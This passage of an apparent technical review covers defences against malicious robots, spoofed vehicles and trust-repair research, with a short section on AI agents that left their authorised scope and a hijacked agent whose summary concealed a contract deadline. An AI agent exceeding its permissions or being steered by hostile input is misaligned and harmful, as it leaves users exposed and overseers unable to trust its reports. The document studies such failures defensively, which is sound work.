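A robot that classifies its neighbours by their radio signals doesn't have to count votes. If the honest robots give the four attackers no weight, they reach 20° after one round. They would also reach it with 40 attackers, although identifying them all would take longer. A robot would still trust an average of 0.7 of the 40 attackers after ten observations, but only 0.03 after 20.

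Ballotta and colleagues prove that their protocol brings the honest robots to agreement with any number of malicious ones. The proof needs several conditions:

- trust observations are right on average, for both honest and malicious senders;
- the honest robots are well enough connected to reach agreement among themselves;
- the communication network stays the same throughout.

The limit on classification errors also requires repeated observations to provide new evidence. Under these conditions, every robot eventually classifies all its neighbours correctly and stops making errors, but no robot can tell when it has reached that point.

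### Speed against accuracy

Early mistakes matter because each round averages only the robots' current values. Suppose the three honest robots trust all four attackers in the first round and reject them from then on. After the first round, all three honest robots are at 60°, and they stay there because averaging identical values doesn't change them.

Ballotta and colleagues solve this by anchoring each robot to its starting value:

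new value = λ × starting value + (1 − λ) × average of trusted values.

The parameter λ is high at first, when a robot has little reason to be confident in its classifications, and falls towards zero as the evidence builds up. Here is how the three robots fare with the same first-round mistake:

| λ in successive rounds | Rounds until headings are within 1° | Final heading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 1 | 60° |
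| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, … | 5 | 31.6° |
| 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, … | 29 | 20.0° |

The anchor limits the initial damage and then pulls the group back towards its starting average. It also keeps the robots' values apart, because each robot has a different starting value. A slower fall in λ therefore gives a more accurate result but delays agreement. Ballotta and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off and let the designer choose the balance for each task. Drones about to collide may need an approximate answer immediately, while robots mapping a building can wait for a more accurate one.

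An earlier method had robots collect observations for a fixed time before they started averaging. In this example, waiting one round would be better than any of the three settings, because the robots would reach 20° in the second round. That would work only because the mistake is known to last one round, but real robots can't know how long to wait, and they would have to start at the same moment. A third option, keeping λ constant, prevents full agreement. Ballotta and colleagues tested their protocol in numerical experiments with platoons of autonomous cars, some of them spoofed.

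### Robots that report a traffic jam

Sometimes a group needs only a yes or no answer and may not have time for repeated observations. Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues (2023, extending their 2022 paper of the same title) tested this case with real robots on a model road network. The robots reported whether roads were congested, and a central computer had to decide which reports to trust during a Sybil attack in which most of the identities in the network were malicious.

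The computer had only one trust observation for each robot, but even that helps. If 60% of the robots are malicious, the 83.5% and 16.9% figures imply that about 77% of the robots that pass the radio test will be honest. Honest robots would remain a majority of the trusted group, on average, until attackers made up about 83% of the network.

Cavorsi and colleagues compared two ways of using the observations. The two-stage method first picks the robots to trust, then uses only their reports to decide whether the road is congested. It requires the largest possible share of malicious robots as an input. The joint method estimates at once which robots are malicious, how often they lie and whether the road is congested. It doesn't require the share of attackers as an input, but it takes more computing. The two-stage method gave the wrong answer 30.5% of the time and the joint method 29%.

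These results show that a malicious majority does not necessarily control the outcome, but a traffic service wrong in three cases out of ten would be of limited use. More observations of each robot should reduce the errors. With 60% of robots malicious and ten independent observations of each, about 98% of the trusted group would be honest. The computer's remaining errors would then come mainly from the honest robots' sensing errors.

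The analysis favours the defender by assuming that the computer has the radio test's error rate and that the malicious robots falsify their reports independently, though real attackers could coordinate. When there are too many attackers, the two-stage method ignores all the reports and chooses whichever road condition is more common.

### Combining location and service records

Physical evidence can catch attacks that behaviour misses, and vice versa. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) combines the two for a fleet of autonomous taxis. An attacker's taxi reports a false location close to a waiting passenger, receives the assignment and never turns up. To avoid detection, it must claim a location within a certain distance of its real one. A shorter distance makes the lie harder to detect but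 lets the taxi target fewer passengers.

The central monitor keeps two scores for each taxi. For the first, it compares the taxi's reported location with an independent reference, such as a redundant sensor, and averages the results over a window. Francos and colleagues calibrated this score with real GPS spoofing data. The second score is a service record. A successful pickup counts in a taxi's favour. If a request expires, the monitor penalises the last taxi assigned to it and any earlier one that should already have made the pickup.

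Each score is used to classify a taxi as cooperative, suspect or adversarial. One adversarial result is enough to remove the taxi permanently, but a taxi is rated cooperative only if both results are cooperative. Suspect taxis keep working while the monitor gathers more evidence, which avoids removing honest taxis too early but gives attackers more time.

In simulations based on San Francisco taxi demand, attackers who limited their lies could still destabilise the service and were hard to detect from location alone. The service record provided the evidence needed to detect them. Undetected attackers also disrupted planning, because the planner looked ahead by simulating taxis that would obey its instructions. With enough attackers, it could produce worse results than a simpler assignment rule that didn't look ahead. Removing the detected attackers restored the planner's advantage.

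The threat model assumes that attackers never serve the passengers assigned to them. One that picked up nine passengers in ten would have a much better service record, like the attacker who lies in every tenth message. The penalty rule may also allow attackers to frame honest taxis. An attacker could hold an assignment until the passenger had almost given up, then report a location further away from the passenger so that the planner reassigned the request. The honest taxi that received it too late would be penalised when the request expired. The attacker would also be penalised if its own pickup was overdue, but removal is permanent, so the fleet could still lose an honest taxi.

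Francos and colleagues also assume there are no fake identities. Their method therefore needs a check like the radio test first, to confirm that each taxi in the record is a separate vehicle.

### Where physical evidence fails

The radio test can be right about the sender even when the data are false. The car with the spoofed positioning receiver from earlier sections passes the test because it has its own antenna and a unique signal pattern. A single hacked robot that transmits under its own name also passes. Gil and colleagues list hacked onboard sensors among the vulnerabilities of these systems, and Ahmad and colleagues leave attacks on cameras, radar and lidar to future work. Checking each reported object or position separately, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues do, addresses this problem more directly than adding another score for the sender.

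A biased trust signal is more dangerous than a noisy one, because repeated observations make the wrong conclusion more likely. Suppose reflections in a warehouse make a malicious robot look honest in 60% of observations. After 100 independent observations, the robot would have a 98% chance of being trusted based on the running total. The same kind of bias could permanently exclude an honest robot in an unlucky position. Observations may also not be independent, because two stationary robots may get the same reflections every time.

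Attackers can also learn what affects the signal. Someone who sets up a separate transmitter for each fake identity, spaced apart, could make the patterns differ. Transmitters cost more than invented names, so the radio test still limits the size of the attack. An attacker who can see whether neighbours follow its reports could try different positions until they do, much as Nasr and colleagues' attackers used the confidence of screening programs to refine their prompts. The proofs for malicious majorities don't cover an attacker who succeeds, because its observations would no longer average below 0.5.

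Evaluators should therefore remeasure the 83.5% and 16.9% figures where the machines will operate, against attackers who know how the test works and can move, add transmitters and adjust their signals. They should report the result for the worst pair of positions as well as the average. For any trust score, they should also record how much damage an attacker does before the system excludes it, how soon it can return, and how many honest machines the system excludes in the meantime.

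## Measuring people's trust before and after an attack

An evaluator can read a machine's trust score from its memory, but has to infer a person's trust in a system from what they say, what they do and how their body reacts. These signals can conflict during the same drive. An attack makes trust harder to measure because the person may not notice it, or may notice it without knowing which parts of the system the attacker has reached.

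### Questionnaires, reliance and physiological signals

Research on cyberattacks and automated driving repeatedly uses two questionnaires. The Trust in Automation Scale (TAS) has 19 items on six topics: the system's reliability and competence, how well the person understands and can predict it, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the person's general readiness to trust, and trust in the automation. The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD) has six items about a situation the person has just experienced, such as how risky it was. Researchers can give people the TAS before and after a whole experiment and the STS-AD after each drive.

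Security isn't one of the TAS's six topics, so a driver who thinks the car drives well but worries that a stranger could take it over has no obvious place to record that concern. Questionnaires can also miss a loss of trust that lasts only a few seconds, and asking about trust during a drive could make people suspicious.

Reliance is easier to observe while it happens. Researchers count how often drivers take over control and note whether they go back to another task, such as reading. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) also had drivers in a simulator report their trust continuously by pressing buttons on the steering wheel. Their mathematical model, which does not cover attacks, assumes that trust may grow when drivers leave the car in control and see it handle the situation. If that is right, taking over affects trust as well as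 revealing it, because someone who takes over at the first sign of an attack never finds out whether the car would have handled it.

Sensors can track a person's gaze, gestures, brain activity or skin response without interrupting the drive. But a person's palms may sweat because of heavy traffic rather than distrust, and a long look at a screen may mean suspicion or curiosity. Researchers need a recording of the same person on an uneventful drive for comparison.

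| Instrument | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Opinions that people are aware of and willing to report | Brief changes; views on security, unless researchers add questions |
| Takeovers | Decisions that directly affect safety | Doubts too weak to prompt action; the reason for taking over |
| Attention to another task | Willingness to stop watching the road | Whether people trust the car or are just following instructions |
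| Gaze, skin response, brain activity | Reactions from moment to moment | What the person is reacting to |

### A ransomware screen in a driving simulator

Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) used several of these instruments together in *Under pressure*. They recruited 38 adults at Coventry University, 37 of whom finished. The volunteers sat in a full-size Ford Focus on a moving base and made three 12-minute trips, in an order that varied between people. Once they switched on the automated mode, the car drove itself along a motorway while they did a word search on paper.

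Nothing failed on one trip. On another, the turn signals didn't appear on the car's screens while the car was overtaking, and no message alerted the driver (the silent failure). On the third, a ransomware screen appeared during the same manoeuvre. It displayed a demand, addressed to the driver by name, for £200 in Bitcoin to protect personal data the driver had typed in before the experiment. The car drove equally well on all three trips and never issued a takeover request.

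| | No failure | Silent failure | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who took over | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Share of recorded drives | 0% | 19% | 27% |
| Drivers who went back to the word search | not reported | 32 | 24 |

The only effect size in the article's text concerns the ransom. Drivers under 33 were more inclined to pay than older ones, with an η² of 0.21. This statistic, eta squared, is the share of the variation in a measure that a factor accounts for. The published test results allow the same calculation for the measures of trust:

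η² = (*F* × df₁)/(*F* × df₁ + df₂),

where *F* is the test statistic and df₁ and df₂ are its degrees of freedom. For a *t*-test, *F* is *t*² and df₁ is 1. Where the same drivers appear in every condition, the result is a partial η², which leaves out stable differences between people.

| Comparison | Published result | η² |
|---|---|---|
| STS-AD scores on the three trips | *F*(2, 68) = 0.88, *p* = 0.42 | 0.03 |
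| STS-AD, drivers who took over and those who didn't, silent failure | *F*(1, 34) = 4.67, *p* = 0.04 | 0.12 |
| The same comparison, ransomware | *F*(1, 36) = 5.09, *p* = 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Going back to the word search, silent failure and ransomware | *t*(34) = 2.50, *p* = 0.02 | 0.16 |

Average trust scores therefore hardly differed between the trips, and TAS scores did not change significantly from before the experiment to after it. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, reports that trust fell, especially after the ransomware. The 2023 article also concludes that trust declined, but its main questionnaire evidence is that drivers who took over gave lower scores than those who didn't. The drivers who took over may have trusted the car less from the start, so the comparison doesn't show that the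 attack lowered anyone's score.

The behavioural evidence is stronger. The degrees of freedom for the word search imply 35 drivers, so about 91% returned to the word search after the silent failure and 69% after the ransomware. Drivers took over nine times after the ransomware and six times after the silent failure, but never on a trip without a failure. If failures made no difference, the chance that all nine takeovers would fall on the same trip, either the ransomware trip or the normal one, would be 2 × 0.5⁹, or 0.4%. For the six takeovers after the silent failure, the equivalent chance would be 3%.

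Only one of those six drivers reported noticing the missing turn signals. The other five may have been reacting to the overtaking manoeuvre or to a vague sense that something was wrong. An evaluator who didn't ask drivers why they took over could easily record these takeovers as responses to the failure. The difference between six and nine takeovers could also easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points fewer takeovers after the ransomware to 29 points more.

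### How well the drivers took over

The drivers who took over steered less steadily than the car did. After the ransomware, the median variation in their steering angle was 13.8, compared with 4.3 for drivers who left the car in control. After the silent failure, the figures were 13.2 and 7.8. However, drivers who took over after the silent failure varied their speed less than the car did, probably because the car had been accelerating to overtake. Those who took over after the ransomware drove more slowly, at a median of 57 mph instead of 61.

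One driver took over after seeing the ransomware and crashed about four seconds later. The car had been driving normally, so the driver's response to an otherwise harmless attack caused the crash.

These comparisons show that people drove differently from the automation, but they might have done so after any sudden takeover. Nobody took over on the trip without a failure, so the study had no ordinary takeover for comparison. A follow-up could ask some drivers to take over at the same point without an attack, to isolate the effect of the ransomware on their driving.

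The drivers' comments help explain the low number of takeovers. Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022), in *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes*, sorted the drivers' answers to an open question. Some drivers couldn't tell whether the attack had reached the driving system or only the tablet. One was "far less confident with the technology", another considered it the carmaker's problem, and a third thought hacking happens only to people who tap the link. Several said the experiment didn't feel real. In general, the drivers worried more about control of the car than about their data.

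The no-failure trip is a useful baseline, but every driver also experienced both failures, and someone who had just seen the ransomware may have been wary on the next trip. Varying the order of the trips spreads this effect across the conditions without removing it. A separate group with three normal trips would show how trust changes when nothing goes wrong. The researchers lost the simulator recordings of five silent-failure trips and four ransomware trips.

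### What the company does before and after

Passengers also judge the company behind the car. In *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust*, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan (2023) of Cardiff University showed people an animated journey in a self-driving car. Beforehand, each participant read a review that rated ten features of the car. The rating for cyber security was 0.8, 3.3 or 4.8 stars out of five. During the journey, the car followed several buses and safely overtook some of them. Then its dashboard malfunctioned, and a message appeared saying that a cyberattack was the cause. Half of the groups then read four positive statements about the company's response, and the other half read four negative ones.

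Participants rated their trust before the journey, after each event and at the end. They didn't know at the start that the experiment was about security. Of the 60 people recruited, 54 gave usable answers, about nine in each of the six groups.

Trust in both the car and the company dropped steeply after the attack, before anyone had read about the response. The type of response then had a large effect on trust in the company (*F*(1, 48) = 30.01, partial η² = 0.38) and a smaller one on trust in the car (*F*(1, 48) = 10.19, partial η² = 0.18). The star rating had no significant effect at that stage (partial η² = 0.03 and 0.04). Participants who blamed the company more also trusted it less, but blame may have reduced their trust, or distrust may have led them to blame it.

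According to the researchers, positive responses led to higher trust. Some of their averages seem to show the opposite if the numbers follow the order of the group names. For example, average trust in the car would be 9.9 for the group with a medium rating and positive response, and 43.0 for the group with a high rating and negative response. The paper doesn't make clear which number belongs to which group, or whether a higher number means more trust.

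*Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported three further experiments by the same team, in the UK and Japan. The first experiment alone had 163 usable participants, the number that the 2023 study needed, by its own calculation, to detect a medium-sized effect. Trust again fell sharply after the attack, but it fell less when the response was positive. Before the attack, people did trust better-prepared cars and companies more this time. The results were largely similar in the two countries.

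These experiments provide good evidence that a company's statements affect what people say about a fictional car, but they don't measure whether people would ride in a real one. A high star rating helps calibrate people's trust only if the rating is accurate, and participants had no way to check that.

### Noticing a hijacked aircraft or vehicle

People who supervise a machine may have to notice an attack that its software misses. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft. No alarm sounded as false navigation data led the pilot towards the wrong airport in one scenario, towards the wrong runway in another, and in a third made the aircraft seem to be losing speed.

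The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers about 2.4 kilometres in that time. The pilots seem to have misread the problem, since all of them initially assumed that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. An evaluator who recorded only response time would miss this mistake, because a pilot who suspects a broken instrument may respond quickly and still trust the false signal.

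Beginners took 52 seconds and the most experienced group took 42. Durieux and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the critical value they used for the test doesn't fit 30 pilots in three groups, so the result needs checking. The pilots rated their confidence in GPS at 4.78 out of 6 before the flights and did not rate it again, so the study doesn't measure how much trust changed. Conditions were harsher than normal because the pilots had no air traffic control or backup systems to help them, but easier because the map display still gave the aircraft's true position.

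Warnings change the task from noticing an attack to judging whether an alarm is right. In a drone simulator, 36 volunteers supervised three or six aircraft at a time. After a warning that someone might be spoofing a drone's position, they could compare its camera view with its location on the map. About half of the warnings were false alarms. The volunteers correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms, and those who took longer to decide were less often right.

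That accuracy would be less impressive if real attacks were rare. If only one notice in 100 were genuine, then out of 10,000 notices the volunteers would correctly report 78 hijackings and wrongly report 1,584. About 95% of the drones they reported as hijacked would not have been. People who experience this many false alarms may also stop checking carefully.

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) compared missed attacks with false alarms. Thirty-two air force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight missions. When an attack occurred without an alert, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. The researchers classed 21.9% of responses to these missed attacks as over-reliance and 17.2% as less desirable. When an alert sounded without an attack, 95.3%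 of responses were highly desirable. The percentages fit 64 responses to missed attacks and 64 to false alarms, or two of each per officer, so 14 responses were classed as over-reliance.

Higher suspicion was associated with slower and worse decisions overall, so a high suspicion score is a poor substitute for checking whether the officer made the right decision. This doesn't mean that officers should be less suspicious, since difficult missions could have caused both the suspicion and the slower, worse decisions.

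AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes tabletop exercises with active military drone pilots. A system told the pilots about an attack and suggested a remedy, such as switching from GPS to less accurate but more trusted inertial navigation. The pilots found the detection useful, but some reacted in ways the designers had not anticipated.

### Hidden attacks and visible ones

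People respond to what they can see of an attack. A passenger in a spoofed car that is moving smoothly sees nothing wrong, whereas a ransomware screen is obvious but may not affect the steering. Passengers are therefore likely to trust the spoofed car too much and the safer car with the ransomware screen too little.

Attackers can deliberately use visible effects. In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew simulated flights during radio attacks on three safety systems. In 38% of cases, they switched off the attacked system. One attack triggered false warnings that the aircraft was too close to the ground. Twenty pilots abandoned their first landing approach, and 12 eventually turned off the warning system. None of those 12 said they would trust it later in the flight.

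Switching off a system that keeps giving false alarms can be sensible, especially when the pilots can see the ground. But it removes the warning for a real emergency. An attacker could cause false alarms and wait for the pilots to disable the system before doing anything dangerous. Researchers who ended a test when the pilots rejected the false alarms would count that distrust as a success and miss the second stage of the attack.

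A visible attack can also be a sign of a deeper one. In the Jeep takeover described earlier, the attackers reached the brakes through the entertainment unit. The Coventry drivers could not know that their ransomware affected only the screen, so taking over was a reasonable precaution. Payre and colleagues propose a warning system, separate from the hacked screen, that could show drivers whether the automation still works.

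### Scoring calibration

To score calibration, evaluators need runs on which people should rely on the system and runs on which they shouldn't. The simplest score is

reliance gap = share of sound runs relied on − share of compromised runs relied on.

It is 100 points for someone who relies on the system exactly when it deserves it, and zero for someone who relies on it equally often in both cases. The gap measures what Lee and See call resolution. The following figures are invented, and the cost assumes that one run in 100 is compromised, that a needless takeover costs 1 unit, and that relying on a compromised car costs 100:

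| Drivers | Rely on sound car | Rely on compromised car | Reliance gap | Cost per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning of attacks | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 95 |
| Accurate warnings | 90% | 20% | 70 points | 30 |
| Frightened by a news report | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 79 |

The first group relies on the car most and would probably give it the highest trust scores. It makes the right decision on about 94% of runs because the car is sound on nearly all of them, but it is the worst protected against an attack. The frightened group avoids most of the harm from attacks but loses most of the benefit of the car. Assuming greater harm from relying on a compromised car would favour the frightened group, so evaluators should publish how much harm they assume each kind of wrong decision causes.

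Attacks that don't affect driving need their own category. On the Coventry trips, drivers left the car in control on all of the normal trips, 81% of those with a silent failure and 73% of those with ransomware. The car was fit to drive every time, so these figures measure lost reliance but can't measure over-reliance. For that, evaluators would need a fourth trip with a dangerous attack on the steering or brakes, run in the simulator so that drivers could fail safely.

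A fair score also has to allow for what people could know. If an attack has no detectable sign, relying on the car is an understandable mistake, and the remedy is a better warning. Evaluators can test whether people lacked information or failed to use it by giving some participants accurate information about the car's condition. If those participants' reliance gap widens, the others lacked information. If it stays narrow, people may not have understood the warning or known how to act on it.

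Participants who expect an attack on every run will look for one, so most runs should be normal, with the attacked runs placed at random among them. As in the vehicle tests, each attacked run needs a matching normal run. Evaluators should record both the final decision and how long participants kept relying on the system after the attack began, because a correct takeover can still come too late.

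### How far trust should fall after one breach

Suppose every car in a fleet runs the same software, and an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that it contains a flaw through which attackers could hijack any of them. If the flaw exists, there is a 50% chance of a confirmed hijacking report within a year. If it doesn't, the chance is 1%, perhaps because someone could still tamper with a single car by hand. A confirmed report then arrives. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the flaw becomes

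(0.10 × 0.50)/(0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.05/0.059 ≈ 85%.

The 85% applies to every car with that software, including those that have never had a problem, so a passenger has good reason to trust an untouched car less after an attack on a car in another city. A burst tyre on one car would be much weaker evidence about the tyres on the others.

The updated probability would be 34% if the initial probability were 1% instead of 10%. It would be 36% if the initial probability stayed at 10% but hijackings without a fleet-wide flaw were ten times more common. A rumour that is 50% likely with the flaw and 25% likely without it raises the probability only from 10% to 18%. People therefore have reason to react much less to an unconfirmed report than to a confirmed one, but a questionnaire given on the day of the news might mostly measure their reaction to the rumour.

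A year without a report is weaker evidence than a single confirmed report. The year without a report lowers the probability of the flaw from 10% to about 5%, while the confirmed report raises it to 85%. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite research showing that trust builds slowly in normal operation and falls quickly after failures. The calculation suggests that some of this imbalance is justified.

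A passenger's risk of being hijacked can be much lower than the 85% chance that the flaw exists. If attackers would hijack one ride in 100,000 when the flaw exists, the report raises the passenger's estimated risk from one in a million to about one in 118,000 per ride. The passenger might reasonably continue to use the car. An operator with 100,000 rides a day has a much stronger reason to suspend the service, because it would expect almost one hijacking a day, up from one every ten days before the report. The risk could be higher still if attackers can take over many cars at once.

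How far someone's trust should fall after an attack depends on what they are deciding. The same evidence can justify different answers about taking one ride, using the service every day, and allowing the whole fleet to operate, so researchers should ask about each separately rather than ask a single question about trust.

### Repairing trust

A company can apologise, explain what happened, compensate people or fix the system. These actions provide very different amounts of evidence about whether the cars are safe. Continuing the example, with the same yearly chances of another report:

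| What follows the confirmed report | Probability that the flaw is still open |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or an apology alone | 85% |
| A year without another hijacking | 74% |
| A patch with a 90% chance of closing the flaw | 8.5% |
| The same patch, then a failed attack by testers who would find an open flaw 80% of the time | 1.8% |

An explanation can also change the probability. If independent investigators established that someone had tampered with that one car by hand, in a way that would be equally likely with or without the flaw, the report would no longer be evidence of a fleet-wide problem, and the probability would return to 10%. If the company merely claimed this, the effect would depend on how often companies make such claims when they are false.

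Psychological research suggests that people respond to more than technical evidence. A review by Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cites a 2024 simulator experiment by Lim and colleagues in which trust recovered only partly after a cyberattack, even when the system worked without errors again. One possible reason, shown in the table, is that error-free driving is weak evidence that the system is secure when the attacker may be waiting.

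Most of the evidence on apologies comes from data breaches. According to the same review, Muzatko and Bansal (2018) found that late disclosure caused a greater immediate loss of trust and left less opportunity to repair it. Strzelecki and Rizun (2022) found that customers were often willing to stay with a company that was open about a breach. Bentley and Ma (2020) tested different parts of an apology and concluded that admitting fault was not enough, and that sincerity, a promise not to let it happen again and an offer to make amends also mattered.

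Those findings may not carry over to a machine that can injure its users. Someone whose password leaks can change it, whereas a passenger depends on the company to fix the car. The Cardiff experiments are closer to this case, but they compared whole sets of positive and negative statements, so they can't show whether the apology, the explanation or the promise of a fix made the difference.

Measuring trust repair by how much trust returns can also mislead. If a sincere apology restores trust while the flaw remains open, calibration gets worse. A better experiment would vary the apology and the patch independently, with four groups that receive neither, only an apology, only a working patch, or both. Participants would then use the system again, on sound and compromised runs. Trust repair succeeds if the gap in reliance between sound and compromised runs widens, whether or not the average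 trust score returns to its old level.

### Public opinion and AI agents

Claims about public trust after an attack often go beyond the evidence. UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025) reports that most people tested in the UK and Japan would never ride in a self-driving car again after a hack, and that emerging evidence from Australia suggests the same. The article doesn't give the percentage or the wording of the question. The research used videos and driving simulations, so it measured what people expected to do after an imagined attack. Phil Morgan, the Cardiff professor who leads the work, says more cautiously in the article that "a lot of people" would probably never get in a self-driving car again.

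The same caution applies to the AI agents that left their authorised scope in 2026. If a company suspends an agent or a regulator opens an inquiry, that shows only how the institution responded. The response may reflect legal duties, commercial pressure or private technical evidence. Public trust could move in the opposite direction, and people might even trust a company more because it stopped the agent.

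To measure an attack's effect on public trust, pollsters need to ask comparable samples the same question before and after it. With 1,000 people in each poll, a fall in trust from 40% to 37% would be within the margin of error for the difference, about 4 percentage points. Pollsters should also ask about trust in a technology that the attack didn't involve. If trust in both falls by 10 points, a general change in mood is a more likely explanation than the attack.

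The driving experiments suggest how to test users of AI agents, but the measures need adapting because users can't take over from an agent reading email in the background the way drivers can take the wheel. Researchers could instead record which permissions users leave switched on, how often they approve an action without opening its details, and whether they check the agent's work. They could compare these choices before and after telling users about a security failure, and do the same with another group told about an ordinary software fault.

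Studies should include agents that attackers have actually compromised in a sandbox, as well as uncompromised ones. In the earlier example of the hidden contract deadline, the hijacked agent's summary looked normal. A user who withdrew the agent's access to email after a warning would be better protected than one who reported less trust on a questionnaire but left every permission in place.

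## Combining the measurements into one judgement

The steps so far give an evaluator a list of risks, attack success rates, a performance curve, trust opinions and a reliance gap. Buyers and regulators have to decide from these results whether to use or approve the system. A single trust score would make that decision much easier.

Tate argues in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* that it isn't useful to speak of trust in autonomous systems as a single thing. Suppose car A scores 0.3 for trustworthiness and 0.9 for its drivers' trust in it, while car B scores 0.6 on both. Both cars average 0.6, but drivers badly over-trust car A. Evaluators should therefore keep people's trust out of any score for the system. It is harder to decide whether they can combine the technical results.

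### Five layers and no common score

DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021), in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, looked for a security metric that covers a whole robot. They found measures for each layer but none for all of them together. They recommend one measure per layer as a starting point:

| Layer | Recommended measure | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Levels 1 to 5 of the Common Criteria, an international security standard | How thoroughly a laboratory evaluated the product |
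| Hardware | Integrity of the component's design | Whether a chip still matches its design |
| Software | Impact score of known vulnerabilities | How much damage an attacker could do |
| Learned components | Distance from a certified region | How close a network comes to a proven level of robustness |
| Suppliers | A scorecard used by Northrop Grumman | The supplier's performance |

A good result for one layer can leave large parts of the system unassessed. Evaluators rated INTEGRITY, an operating-system kernel from Green Hills, at level 6+ on the Common Criteria's seven-level scale. They didn't examine the device drivers, the applications or the hardware, which might leak information from the kernel.

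The five measures also mean different things, even after an evaluator scales them all from 0 to 1. A higher Common Criteria level means the evaluation was more thorough, not that the protection is stronger. The evaluator has to reverse the vulnerability impact scale before combining it with the others, because a higher impact means more damage.

### Attack graphs and Bayesian networks

DiLuoffo and Michalson propose linking the layers in a Bayesian network, which can draw on attack graphs. An attack graph is a diagram of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal and the conditions each step requires. In their example, an attacker exploits a flaw in a remote-login program to take over one computer after another.

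One tool in the survey builds such a graph automatically. It scans a network to find how the machines connect, then looks up their known flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database, which rates severity from 0 to 10. It also estimates the risk from each flaw, which depends on whether a patch exists and the owner has installed it.

In a Bayesian network, each step or component becomes a node with a table of probabilities. The table gives the chance of each outcome for every combination of outcomes at the nodes that directly influence it, called its parents. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of a complete sequence of events:

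P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ).

Ten yes-or-no nodes have 1,024 possible combinations, but if no node has more than two parents, the tables need at most 40 probabilities.

The network can also update estimates in both directions. DiLuoffo and Michalson compare a low-cost hobbyist processor board with one from Texas Instruments, and give each board two parent nodes, its hardware rating and its supplier rating. Marking a supplier as unsatisfactory changes the estimate for the board, and entering new evidence about the board changes the estimates for its hardware and supplier.

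However, although the calculation is exact, somebody still has to judge the values that go into the tables. DiLuoffo and Michalson rate the Texas Instruments board higher "by intuition", citing its US manufacturer, better supplier ratings and sounder hardware design. The vulnerability database can't supply all of these values, since researchers don't yet know every way to attack an autonomous system. For example, a painted road sign can mislead a car that has no flaw a network scan would find.

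Their formula for each layer has a more basic problem:

trust metric = level × reward × damage × likelihood of attack.

Here the level is the layer's security rating, reward is the probability that an attack would benefit the attacker, and damage is the probability that it would harm the system. Suppose the level is 0.8, and reward and damage are both 0.5. If the likelihood of attack rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the trust metric rises from 0.02 to 0.18, which is presumably the opposite of what the researchers intended. Multiplying the level by 1 − (reward × damage × likelihood) would at least make the score fall, from 0.78 to 0.62.

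They also write that the layer scores should be summed, but their formula for the whole system is the joint probability above, which gives the chance of one particular combination of ratings, not a trust score. The survey leaves defining the metrics to future work. Five years later, Máté and colleagues still found no agreed, measurable list of characteristics to put into such a network.

### Procedures and a fitness test

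Later proposals put more weight on how to gather and check evidence. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed over 60 papers and standards and grouped the qualities they found into eight categories, including security, reliability and ethics. Their assessment has six stages:

1. Choose the qualities that matter for the application and rate the risk of failing on each.
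2. Find a standard and a metric for each quality.
3. Assess each quality, using more independent methods where the risk is higher.
4. Check whether the evidence agrees and meets the minimum level.
5. Present the results to engineers, regulators and users.
6. Improve and reassess the system if it fails, or monitor it in operation if it passes.

For the public, Chance and colleagues suggest a star rating. The lowest rating requires one assessment method and minimum compliance with standards, and is enough only for low-risk uses. The middle rating, for low to moderate risk, requires one or two methods, a higher level of compliance and an attempt to calibrate users' trust. The top rating requires at least two diverse methods, full compliance with the guidelines and extensive work on that calibration. For specialists, they prefer a chart that shows every quality beside its minimum. In their made-up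 example, a robot swarm does well on task performance but fails on idle rate because too many robots have nothing to do.

The minimum levels stop a strong result from cancelling out a weak one. Counting diverse methods is less reliable under attack, because two methods can miss the same attack. For example, a simulation and a track test might both show that a car resists a sticker on a stop sign, but miss a redesigned sticker that neither team tried. For security, the methods should also differ in the attacks they cover.

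In *Managing Trustworthiness in Advanced Autonomous Systems*, Sarathy, Chin and colleagues (2025) start from the mission instead of the components. They state the security properties the whole system must have in a formal language, translate them into specifications for each subsystem, and verify those by conventional methods. Their examples come from an autonomous aircraft. For the braking car, engineers might start with the rule that a false message must never cause an emergency stop, then derive what the radar, the message software and the brake controller each have to do.

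A "must never" rule of this kind can be hard to include in a normal purchasing process. Fasano and Silva report that US military acquisition has no structured way to develop, manage and test requirements about what an autonomous system must not do.

The simplest composite score comes from the Naval Postgraduate School. In *Technology Trust*, Anderson and Mun (2021) give hardware, algorithms and links 0 to 100 points each and add up the points. To make the format familiar to military users, they copied it from the US Marine Corps fitness test, which scores pull-ups, crunches and a three-mile run the same way.

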